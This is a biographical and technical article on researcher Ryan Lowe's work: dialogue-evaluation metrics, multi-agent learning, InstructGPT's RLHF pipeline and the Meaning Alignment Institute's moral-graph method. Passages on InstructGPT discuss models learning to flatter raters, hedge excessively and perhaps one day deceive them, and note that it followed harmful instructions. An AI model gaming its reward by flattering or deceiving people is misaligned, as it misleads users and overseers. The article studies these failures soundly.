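# Ryan Lowe: from dialogue research to InstructGPT and the Meaning Alignment Institute

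## Measuring machine communication: research at McGill and first internships

Ryan Lowe is a machine-learning researcher who started out working on chatbots as a graduate student at McGill University in Montreal. Much of his work there dealt with how to tell whether a machine has communicated well. He later co-led the InstructGPT project at OpenAI, where he worked on training models to follow people's instructions. Since then he has worked on describing what people value, and lately on institutions as well as AI systems. He is now at the Meaning Alignment Institute, where he works with Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord. Nearly all of his work is collaborative, and most of his early papers have two or more equal first authors.

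A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which it can then generate. Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to get a higher numerical reward. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action or words. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to, though people disagree about what it should pursue.

Lowe earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and engineering, with a robotics option, at Queen's University, and then a master's in computer science at McGill. The Org, a business directory, lists both degrees and dates his graduate years at McGill from September 2014 to February 2020. According to Lowe's web page, Joelle Pineau supervised his doctorate. By 2019 he also listed Mila, the Montreal AI institute, as an affiliation. He wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Learning and evaluating neural network models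 for human-machine communication* (2020), at McGill, though one online directory wrongly lists his doctorate as from Carnegie Mellon. During his graduate studies, he did research internships at OpenAI and Facebook AI.

### The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus

By 2015, researchers in computer vision and speech recognition had made fast progress by training neural networks on very large datasets. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, suspected that dialogue research lagged because it lacked such a dataset. They built one from the public chat rooms where users of the Ubuntu operating system ask each other for technical help. Up to 20 conversations go on in these rooms at once, but people usually open a message with the name of the person they are answering, so the researchers could extract two-person conversations automatically. They kept the 932,429 dialogues with at least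 three turns, which contain about 7 million messages and 100 million words.

In their test task, a program reads the conversation so far and picks the true next message out of ten candidates, nine of them random messages from elsewhere in the test data. Nobody has to label anything, since the chat log already contains the right answer. After training on an eighth of the data, an LSTM (a neural network that reads text word by word and keeps a running summary) picked correctly 60.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% for a simple word-matching baseline.

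Lowe and his colleagues chose this task partly because they saw no cheap and meaningful way to grade a reply that a program had composed itself. Lowe spent most of the next two years on that problem.

### Why word overlap fails

Suppose someone writes that their laptop will not wake up after they close the lid. The answer in the log, which researchers call the reference reply, is "Try holding the power button for ten seconds." A chatbot asks "Which graphics driver are you using?", a sensible question that shares no words with the reference. The reply "Try holding the door for ten seconds" would be useless, yet six of its seven words occur in the reference.

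BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that dialogue researchers had borrowed, depends on exactly this kind of overlap. For each length n from one word up to N (usually four), it takes the share $P_n$ of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines the shares:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \log P_n\Big)$$

The weights $\beta_n$ are usually equal, and b is a penalty for short candidates. With N = 2, the reply about the door gets roughly 0.66 out of 1 and the question about the driver gets 0. This is tolerable in translation, because a sentence has a limited number of good translations, but a remark in conversation has far more good answers.

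Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, measured how serious this problem was. They asked 25 volunteers from their own computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. The volunteers read 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu corpus, each with five candidate replies: a random message, one reply from each of three dialogue systems, and one written by a person. The researchers dropped two raters who agreed too little with the others. They correlated the remaining ratings with BLEU, the similar overlap scores ROUGE and METEOR, and three embedding scores, which represent words as vectors that lie close together when the words have similar meanings.

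On the Ubuntu data, no automatic score correlated significantly with the human ratings. On the Twitter data, the highest correlation was only 0.36, from a version of BLEU that uses one- and two-word sequences. Lowe and several of the same researchers returned to the data for *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) and found that each message still began with a marker identifying the speaker. BLEU had counted these markers as matching words. When the researchers removed them, the correlation fell to 0.07.

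| Score | Twitter, 2016 | Ubuntu, 2016 | Twitter, markers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.358 | 0.038 | 0.065 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.342 | 0.122 | 0.139 |
| ROUGE | 0.124 | 0.054 | −0.083 |
| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.063 | not given |
| Embedding average | 0.226 | −0.139 | not given |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.948 | 0.955 | not given |

(The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The first two columns come from Liu and colleagues, the last from Lowe and colleagues.)

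A hundred replies per dataset is too small a sample to tell a weak correlation from none. Still, the ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at about 0.95 on the same replies, so disagreement among the raters cannot explain the gap. I think it is more worrying that the embedding scores did separate newer neural models from simple baselines by statistically significant margins. A researcher who looked only at those scores could have confidently reported progress without knowing whether people would like the replies any better.

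Liu and colleagues had no replacement ready in 2016, but they suggested collecting human ratings and training a model to predict them. They also said that learning to grade conversation might be no easier than learning to converse, in which case researchers would have to keep paying people to do the grading.

### ADEM

In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe and Michael Noseworthy, as equal first authors, tried the suggestion with a model called ADEM, short for automatic dialogue evaluation model. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. Some of the replies came from three dialogue systems and the rest from people.

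ADEM uses a recurrent network to turn three texts into vectors: the conversation so far (**c**), the reference reply (**r**) and the candidate reply (**r̂**). It then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbf{c} \cdot M\hat{\mathbf{r}} \;+\; \mathbf{r} \cdot N\hat{\mathbf{r}} \;-\; \alpha\Big)$$

The first term is high when the candidate fits the conversation, and the second is high when the candidate resembles the reference reply. The constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5. Training adjusts the matrices M and N to reduce the squared difference between the score and the human rating. The recurrent network had already learned its vectors by predicting the next message in Twitter conversations, so training had to fit only the two matrices to the scarce human ratings.

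ADEM's scores for 616 replies held back for testing had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings, compared with 0.147 for ROUGE and 0.120 for BLEU-2. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.) When Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of replies, the correlation rose to 0.954, but this was based on only four data points, one for each source.

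ADEM did worse in a test that was closer to how people would use it. The researchers removed one source of replies from the training data and then had ADEM grade only that source. The correlation averaged 0.130, and for one dialogue system it was 0.027. This result mattered most because an automatic grader is meant to grade new systems. The abstract nonetheless presented generalisation to unseen systems as a success, and the paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

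Lowe later criticized the paper in an essay on the website ML Retrospectives. A student had written to him after trying ADEM on 84 handmade replies. Short replies averaged 3.5 whether or not they were relevant, while the true replies averaged 3.1 and those labelled "trash" averaged 2.9. Lowe attributed the bias toward short replies to the data, because the team had paid its workers poorly and given them no reason to write at length, so they wrote the shortest acceptable replies. The team had noticed the bias and tried to correct it by training the model on more replies of under-represented lengths, but Lowe came to think this had not fully worked.

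Lowe admitted that before publication the team had run ADEM on the ratings from the 2016 study and found no correlation with human judgement. They put this down to differences in how they had collected the data. Lowe wrote that it "should have been a red flag" and that the paper should have mentioned it. He also said that the team had hand-picked the sample replies in the paper's main table without telling readers. He took full responsibility for the flaws.

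Outside researchers also criticised ADEM. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested the model with adversarially altered replies and found that merely reversing the word order could cause scoring errors. On his web page, Lowe advised against using ADEM to evaluate dialogue systems, but guessed that the approach might work better with improvements and at a larger scale. InstructGPT's reward model later applied the same idea, a network that predicts human judgements of text, at a larger scale.

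### The Retrospectives project

The trouble with ADEM led Lowe to a more general complaint about his field. In *Introducing Retrospectives*, his 2019 article in The Gradient, he wrote about what he called "paper debt", the gap between what an author knows about a paper and what its readers can find out. Researchers leave out failed experiments because reporting them makes acceptance less likely, and they discuss doubts that arise after publication only in private. Lowe gave himself as an example. He had been telling colleagues that he would not use ADEM yet, while the published paper still described it more favorably.

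His remedy was ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers could publish informal critiques of their own past papers, but not of other people's. The site's *FAQ* credits Lowe with the original idea, in conversation with Pineau and others at Facebook AI Montreal, and lists him among twelve maintainers. The organisers saw possible value in critiques of other people's work too, but they wanted to make it normal for researchers to admit the drawbacks of their own. They also ran a workshop in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, whose *Retrospectives* page describes the workshop as an attempt to start a new kind of scientific publication. It is hard to say whether the project changed how researchers write. The ADEM essay is a good argument for the format, because no outsider could have known about the discarded test.

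### MADDPG

During his internship at OpenAI, Lowe moved from studying conversation to studying groups of learning agents. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) addressed a difficulty that arises when several agents learn at once. For example, when two robots are learning to pass each other in a corridor, the first may find that moving left works because the second usually moves out of the way. If the second robot's policy then changes, the same move causes a collision. From the first robot's perspective, the environment has changed and its stored experience is now misleading, which is a serious problem for methods that learn by replaying old experience.

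Chance also makes learning harder. Lowe and colleagues worked through a case in which N agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and receive a reward only if all of them choose 1. The probability that a single trial moves learning in the right direction is $0.5^N$, which for ten agents is less than one in a thousand.

Their method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), builds on a common design with two networks: an actor, the policy that chooses actions, and a critic, which guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward those actions will bring. In MADDPG, each agent's critic receives every agent's actions, plus information such as everyone's observations, while each actor receives only its own agent's observations. Once everyone's actions are known, the corridor is predictable again, because the same state and actions lead to the same outcomes even if the agents'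 policies have changed. Only the actors are needed after training, so the agents can then operate without access to one another's observations.

For agent i, with policy $\mu_i$, parameters $\theta_i$ and observation $o_i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J(\mu_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},a \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i} Q_i^{\mu}(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \ldots, a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

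Here $Q_i$ is the critic, **x** is the shared information and $\mathcal{D}$ is the store of past experience. The second factor gives the change in agent i's action that would most raise the critic's estimate. The first factor converts that into a change in the actor's parameters. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents' rewards can conflict and the method also covers competition.

In one test, a speaker knew the colour of a target landmark but could not move, and a listener could move but did not know the colour. After 25,000 episodes of training, MADDPG listeners reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends. The older methods tended to produce a listener that ignored the messages and went to the middle of the landmarks. A drawback of MADDPG's design is that the critic's input grows with every added agent. According to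 *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used, but other researchers have adopted the centralised critic extensively.

### Emergent communication

At Facebook AI, Lowe worked on emergent communication, in which agents start with meaningless symbols and may develop a shared code because it earns them reward. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues showed that researchers can easily mistake other behaviour for such a code. Two agents exchanged symbols and then played a simple game with random payoffs. Each agent's symbols carried information about its own next move, which looked like communication. A standard measure of this link gave 0.202 in the smallest games. When the researchers replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other agent, so that the messages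 could not be useful, the measure was still 0.198. The link arose because the same network layers chose both moves and symbols, and it nearly vanished when the researchers used separate layers. They called an informative message "positive signaling" and an effect on the recipient "positive listening". They proposed testing for positive listening directly, by changing a message and checking whether the recipient's behaviour changes. In 89.3% of the smallest games, it made almost no difference. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adopted the distinction.

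The following year Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, asked how to get from private codes to human language. Agents can imitate examples of human language or practise with each other for reward (self-play). In two games, one with an artificial language and one with English image captions, agents did best when they learned from all the available examples before any self-play. Some researchers had hoped to do the reverse, letting agents invent a language first and translating it afterwards. A small experiment with ten words suggests why starting with examples worked better. After learning a few of the words from examples, agents made sensible guesses about others during self-play. When self-play came first, the later examples corrected only the words they covered. Even when trained on examples first, 50 agents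 that differed only in their random starting points often disagreed about the same image, and combining several agents into one improved performance in the caption game.

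## Training on human preferences: InstructGPT at OpenAI

Lowe joined OpenAI's safety team while still finishing his doctorate, in November 2019 according to The Org. He worked in a small group, led at first by Paul Christiano, that was developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. ADEM also predicted human judgments, but only to grade dialogue systems. RLHF uses the predictions to train the system, which can therefore learn the predictor's mistakes.

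The group first tried the method on summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) moved on to whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Lowe worked full-time on both projects for most of their duration but led neither.

Lowe had a larger role in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the group trained to follow instructions. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the team. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that Lowe "ultimately led" the effort to apply the group's results in production. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, has twenty authors, nine of them primary, and lists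 Lowe and Leike as team leads and Lowe as corresponding author. OpenAI later credited Lowe with research on deployment, alignment and post-training for GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

### From predicting text to following instructions

GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet rather than to do what a user asks. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) gives an example from Leike. Someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

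Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to act on what its user meant, an aim known as intent alignment. This covered explicit requests, such as a two-paragraph limit, and unstated ones, such as not making up facts. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they called labelers, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI customers trying out early versions of the model.

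In the first step, labelers wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. The later steps started from this supervised model.

In the second step, labelers ranked four to nine machine-written replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. Ranking saves time because an ordering of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons, and an ordering of nine contains 36. Each comparison shows which reply the labeler ranked higher, but not why.

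The researchers then trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. For one comparison, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the reply the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other reply and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

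Suppose the reward model gives one story about frogs a score of 2.5 and another 1.5, and a labeler prefers the first. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model had in effect given this choice a 73% probability. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler had preferred the second story, the gap would have been −1, the predicted probability 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69 whichever story the labeler preferred. Because the loss depends only on the gap between scores, the researchers could choose any zero point, and they set it at the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations.

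Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, so when the researchers shuffled them together, the reward model overfitted (it memorized its training data) after a single pass. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs in a ranking together and averaging the loss over them. In a test with five groups of labelers, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and the choices of a new group 69.6% of the time. Two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

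The third step was reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The policy, which starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to raise the score. The full objective has two more terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

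The term with β penalizes the policy, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$, for drifting away from the supervised model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$. If the policy is ten times as likely as the supervised model to give a certain reply, the logarithm is about 2.3. If β were 0.1, that reply would lose about 0.23 points of reward.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what the labelers judged. ADEM had done badly at grading systems absent from its training data, and training keeps changing the policy into a system absent from the reward model's data. Researchers can also collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs and train a new reward model on them, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs from supervised models.

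The γ term rewards the policy for continuing to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$. The researchers added it after finding that reinforcement learning had damaged some of the model's other abilities.

### What the training changed

Labelers preferred the replies of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions. To make that comparison fair, Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, and Almeida's prompt won. A separate set of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. For the largest model, the two training stages together took less than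 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

These comparisons were the main measure of success, and they closely resembled the training signal because similar people ranked replies to similar prompts in both. Results on the other tests were more mixed.

The first version of the paper reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common falsehoods. In the published version, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only "more often" and thanked two researchers, Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, for pointing out that the automatic scores had overstated the gains. Lowe had spent years at McGill warning about misleading automatic scores. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT improved more clearly on tasks such as summarization,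 where the reply should contain only information from the prompt. It made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but without that request the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. The researchers wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm. During training, the researchers had asked labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness.

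Reinforcement learning without the pretraining term also lowered scores on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". Adding the term reduced the losses and took InstructGPT past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP.

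OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its customers in January 2022. Leike told Kahn that the model still sometimes ignored instructions or said something toxic.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model with the preferences of a particular group of people, rather than with human values, and they traced where those preferences came from.

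The labelers were paid workers, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, so the labelers' choices partly reflected OpenAI's. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and a customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. The paper gives the example of a company that wants a model to keep users on its platform for as long as possible. The customers also weren't a cross-section of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's networks.

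To save money, the researchers usually had only one labeler judge each comparison, so the training data mostly didn't show where labelers disagreed. They also doubted that averaging preferences was always right, since a minority group's judgment should perhaps count for more when a text mainly affects that group. They thought it was impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once, and suggested training models that could adopt the preferences of different groups. But someone would still have to decide which groups, and such models might also affect people outside them.

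Lowe discussed the project in early 2023, when he and Long Ouyang were the guests on the first episode of the podcast Deep Papers. In the excerpts in Arize AI's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, he credited Christiano with the document that first proposed the project. He said it aimed to make current language models useful and truthful while limiting harm. He also said that if a model is terrible at writing summaries, there is little point in ranking its bad summaries against each other, and it is better to show it good ones first.

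Lowe said he was particularly interested in "moving beyond the framework of essentially aligning to the average labeler". He said OpenAI did not want to be the "moral dictator" that decides which values are correct, and he expected the problem to need social as well as technical work. He also worried that a system that optimizes for high rankings is optimizing for "producing outputs that sound good to humans". He did not think models were yet finding deceptive ways to do this, but thought more powerful ones might.

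### Learning what raters like

The group's own results already showed milder signs of this. InstructGPT learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that it hedged because the labelers, who had been told to reward humility about what one knows, favored hedged answers. InstructGPT also tended to go along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspected that this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises.

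The summarization models had learned to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that length explained about a third of their larger feedback-trained model's advantage over the supervised one. Longer summaries can be better because they cover more, but raters who just liked length would have produced the same result.

Flattery can arise in the same way. If people tend to rank a reply that agrees with them above one that corrects them, an accurate reward model will give agreement a high score, and the policy will learn to agree. Making the reward model more accurate would not help, because it would also predict this preference more accurately. The drift penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not target flattery. The InstructGPT study was not well suited to detecting the problem. Labelers checked replies for made-up facts, harmful advice and expressions of opinion,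 among other things, but had no checkbox for flattery. They also judged replies to other people's prompts, so they had less reason than the original user to enjoy a compliment.

Human feedback remained part of OpenAI's training after InstructGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists RLHF as the stage that followed pretraining, but gives no details of the data or method. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, recounts how Anthropic began to replace human feedback with feedback from AI models in its work on Constitutional AI, and then also used models to write tests and look for failures. Ngo thinks Anthropic now relies on this help too heavily to reliably track whether its models are deceiving it. At Anthropic, at least, human comparisons therefore make up a smaller part of the process than they did for InstructGPT, though models are still trained on judgments of their outputs.

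### Safety research or product development?

InstructGPT came from an alignment team, and it also made OpenAI's main product easier to use. Researchers have argued ever since about whether it mattered more as alignment research or as a product improvement.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI in 2021, thinks alignment researchers helped the leading AI companies advance quickly in the name of safety. He sees very little difference between the series of papers that led to InstructGPT and what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done. ChatGPT then used InstructGPT's techniques and brought many billions of dollars into the field. Ngo's criticism applies mainly to Christiano, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, who shaped the research program before Lowe led its application to products.

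Christiano had defended the program in January 2023. He argued that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can make progress on harder problems, partly because few people will take a predicted failure of RLHF seriously until someone builds it and it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a model that learns from expensive human evaluations. He accepted that RLHF made AI more useful, but thought it had little effect on the pace of progress. His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

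Much of this depends on how far RLHF improves on imitating good examples. Christiano thought that imitation worked nearly as well and that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without reinforcement learning. Oliver Habryka, in a comment on the post, found this baffling. He saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had its effect because it was conversational and easy to access, and because the public had not noticed how good the models already were.

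Ngo sides with Habryka, but his main evidence is weaker than he thinks. He cites the finding that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a model more than 100 times as large, which he takes to have already learned from demonstrations. According to the paper's text, the larger model was plain GPT-3. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the demonstrations. Ngo also points to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and behaved erratically, but that is a single case with many other differences.

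The summarization work offers Christiano better support. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. This result is not quite conclusive, because the supervised model had imitated summaries by ordinary Reddit users, whereas Christiano had in mind imitation of good examples. In the InstructGPT evaluations, reinforcement learning did improve on imitation of the labelers' demonstrations, though by less than the headline comparison suggests.

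Lowe did not address the dispute in the Deep Papers interview, but one of his remarks fits Christiano's explanation. He found it funny that the model underlying ChatGPT had been available for much of the previous year and had become popular only when people could use it for free as an assistant.

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have hidden how capable the models were, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt. Ngo distrusts this kind of reasoning. He writes that safety researchers have used it to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that another would limit progress later. Work done earlier usually lets people do more later, and he thinks anyone who claims the opposite should have to show it.

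They also disagree about whether the promised next steps arrived. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, they never did. The book project is a partial exception. Wu and colleagues had a model summarize short passages and then summarize the summaries, so that labelers could judge the later stages without reading the book. This was a working example of AI helping people supervise AI, although the model's summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

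Ngo objects that people who set out to do one thing and achieved the reverse have not publicly accounted for it, and he counts his own years at OpenAI among the failures. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Christiano's view that RLHF mattered little commercially is hard to reconcile with the assessment of the InstructGPT team. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF had done more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size, at a small fraction of the cost. They meant this as an argument for investing in alignment, but it would have given a company with no interest in safety the same reason to adopt the method.

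## From preferences to values: leaving OpenAI and the moral graph

By early 2023 Lowe was saying he wanted to get beyond aligning models to the average labeler. A year later he had left OpenAI and helped publish a proposal for doing so. In *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, Lowe (2024) wrote that over the past year he had gravitated toward the question "what do we align to?" and found it extremely hard.

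He did not say there when or why he left OpenAI. In May 2024 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), listed him among seven safety researchers who had left in the previous six months. According to a footnote in Lowe's paper, which came out that spring, he was at OpenAI for most of the work. He therefore probably left between November 2023 and April 2024. Jan Leike, also on the list, said when he resigned that safety had taken a back seat to products. Lowe praised Leike as a colleague, but we can't infer from that whether Lowe left for the same reason.

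### Joining the institute

The Meaning Alignment Institute is a nonprofit that took its name in August 2023, at first as "The Institute for Meaning Alignment". Joe Edelman, a philosopher and entrepreneur who had designed metrics for Couchsurfing and Facebook, ran it with Oliver Klingefjord. Lowe first appears in its publications that October, when Edelman and Klingefjord thanked him for comments on a draft.

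He then became an adviser and a donor. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord asked for money to train an open-source model on the group's ideas and named Lowe as the project's adviser. Lowe gave $5,000 of the $5,550 raised. In a comment with his donation, he explained that he had spent many months of the previous year thinking about how to align AI with human values and looking for the best teams already working on it, and that he ranked Edelman and Klingefjord's team first.

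Lowe does not seem to have been a founder of the institute. Two podcast episodes, Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024) and RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman Co-Founder of Meaning Alignment Institute*, introduce Edelman as a co-founder. The institute's short profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face names no founders. In December 2024 Lowe still called the institute's researchers "my collaborators".

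OpenAI funded much of the early work through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant program. The trial described below took place in 2023, and Klingefjord credits the work with OpenAI to Edelman, himself and Ivan Vendrov. The method therefore seems to predate Lowe's work on the paper, although he was one of its three authors.

### What should a model aim at?

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argued that intent alignment, the goal of InstructGPT, is not enough. A model faithfully helping a political party win votes might, under pressure from rival parties, produce campaigns so persuasive that the public can no longer tell what is true. The model would be doing what the party asked while leaving everyone else worse off. Laws could help, but the authors expected AI to improve much faster than laws change, so they also wanted to shape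 the models' behavior.

They split the problem into three stages: collecting values from people, reconciling them into an "alignment target", and training a model on that target. The paper covers the first two. An alignment target is any data structure that researchers can turn into a training objective. InstructGPT's target was its collection of ranked replies.

The paper sets six criteria for a good target. It should be fine-grained enough to guide a model that advises a doctor in one conversation and an angry couple in the next. It should generalize to situations nobody has faced, and it should improve as more people contribute, without becoming blander. The other three criteria are political. The target should be hard for outsiders to manipulate, the people it affects should be able to endorse it as legitimate, and anyone should be able to audit it by tracing a model's reply back to the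 values behind it.

By these criteria, Lowe and his co-authors found RLHF, including the version he had helped make standard, low in legitimacy and hard to audit. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, uses a model to judge replies against a short list of written principles. The principles are easier to read than a set of rankings, but they are often vague, and nothing settles which one applies when two conflict. Anthropic also tried a collective version, in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them through Polis, an online discussion tool. The statements that won broad support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

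### Values, slogans and preferences

The authors took their idea of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are the criteria people use to make choices, apart from those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something they cherish.

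To make this precise enough for a model, Klingefjord and colleagues asked what criteria a person pays attention to when choosing. They called each criterion an attentional policy, and called a policy constitutive if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, not just as a way to get something else. They defined a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a certain kind of choice.

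"Honesty" covers several values under this definition. One person tries to be honest by watching for doubts about their evidence, another by looking for wording the listener won't misread, and a third by noticing whether their words feel true to themselves. A model would need quite different instructions for each.

The definition excludes slogans such as "Abortion is murder" or "Defund the police", which justify one political arrangement over another without mentioning what the speaker attends to in life. It also excludes preferences, because what people prefer depends on the options they know about. In his Clearer Thinking interview, Edelman argued that people disagree much less about values than about policies. For example, he found that "My body, my choice" had behind it the idea that people grow by wrestling with their own decisions, which many opponents of abortion could accept.

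This claim is partly true by definition, because an interviewer that keeps asking until it gets past whatever is divisive will get answers that look less divided. The disagreement may still matter when a model has to address abortion itself.

### From an interview to a graph

The method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a question that a user might ask ChatGPT. Participants in the trial chose one of three questions: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used.

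A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant offers a rule or slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It may also ask about a time when the participant lived by the value, or about someone they admire who does. It uses the answers to write a value card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to attend to.

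Many participants describe the same value in different words, so the system merges cards. It searches for existing cards with similar lists, and a language model checks whether someone following the new card would attend to exactly the same things as someone following an existing one. If so, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits; otherwise, the system adds the new card to the pool.

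Participants next judge which values are wiser. In the paper, value A is wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, perhaps because A captures what was important in B. Most people would find that hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes short stories about someone who used to live by one value and now lives by another. In one story, a parent who cared about instilling discipline realizes that they really wanted their child to achieve things, and that curiosity leads there more reliably. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.

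Where enough participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second and label it with a context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The result is a moral graph. Formally, the method is a function

$$\text{MGE}: (S, U) \rightarrow (C, V, E)$$

which takes scenarios *S* and participants *U* and returns contexts *C*, values *V* and arrows (edges) *E*.

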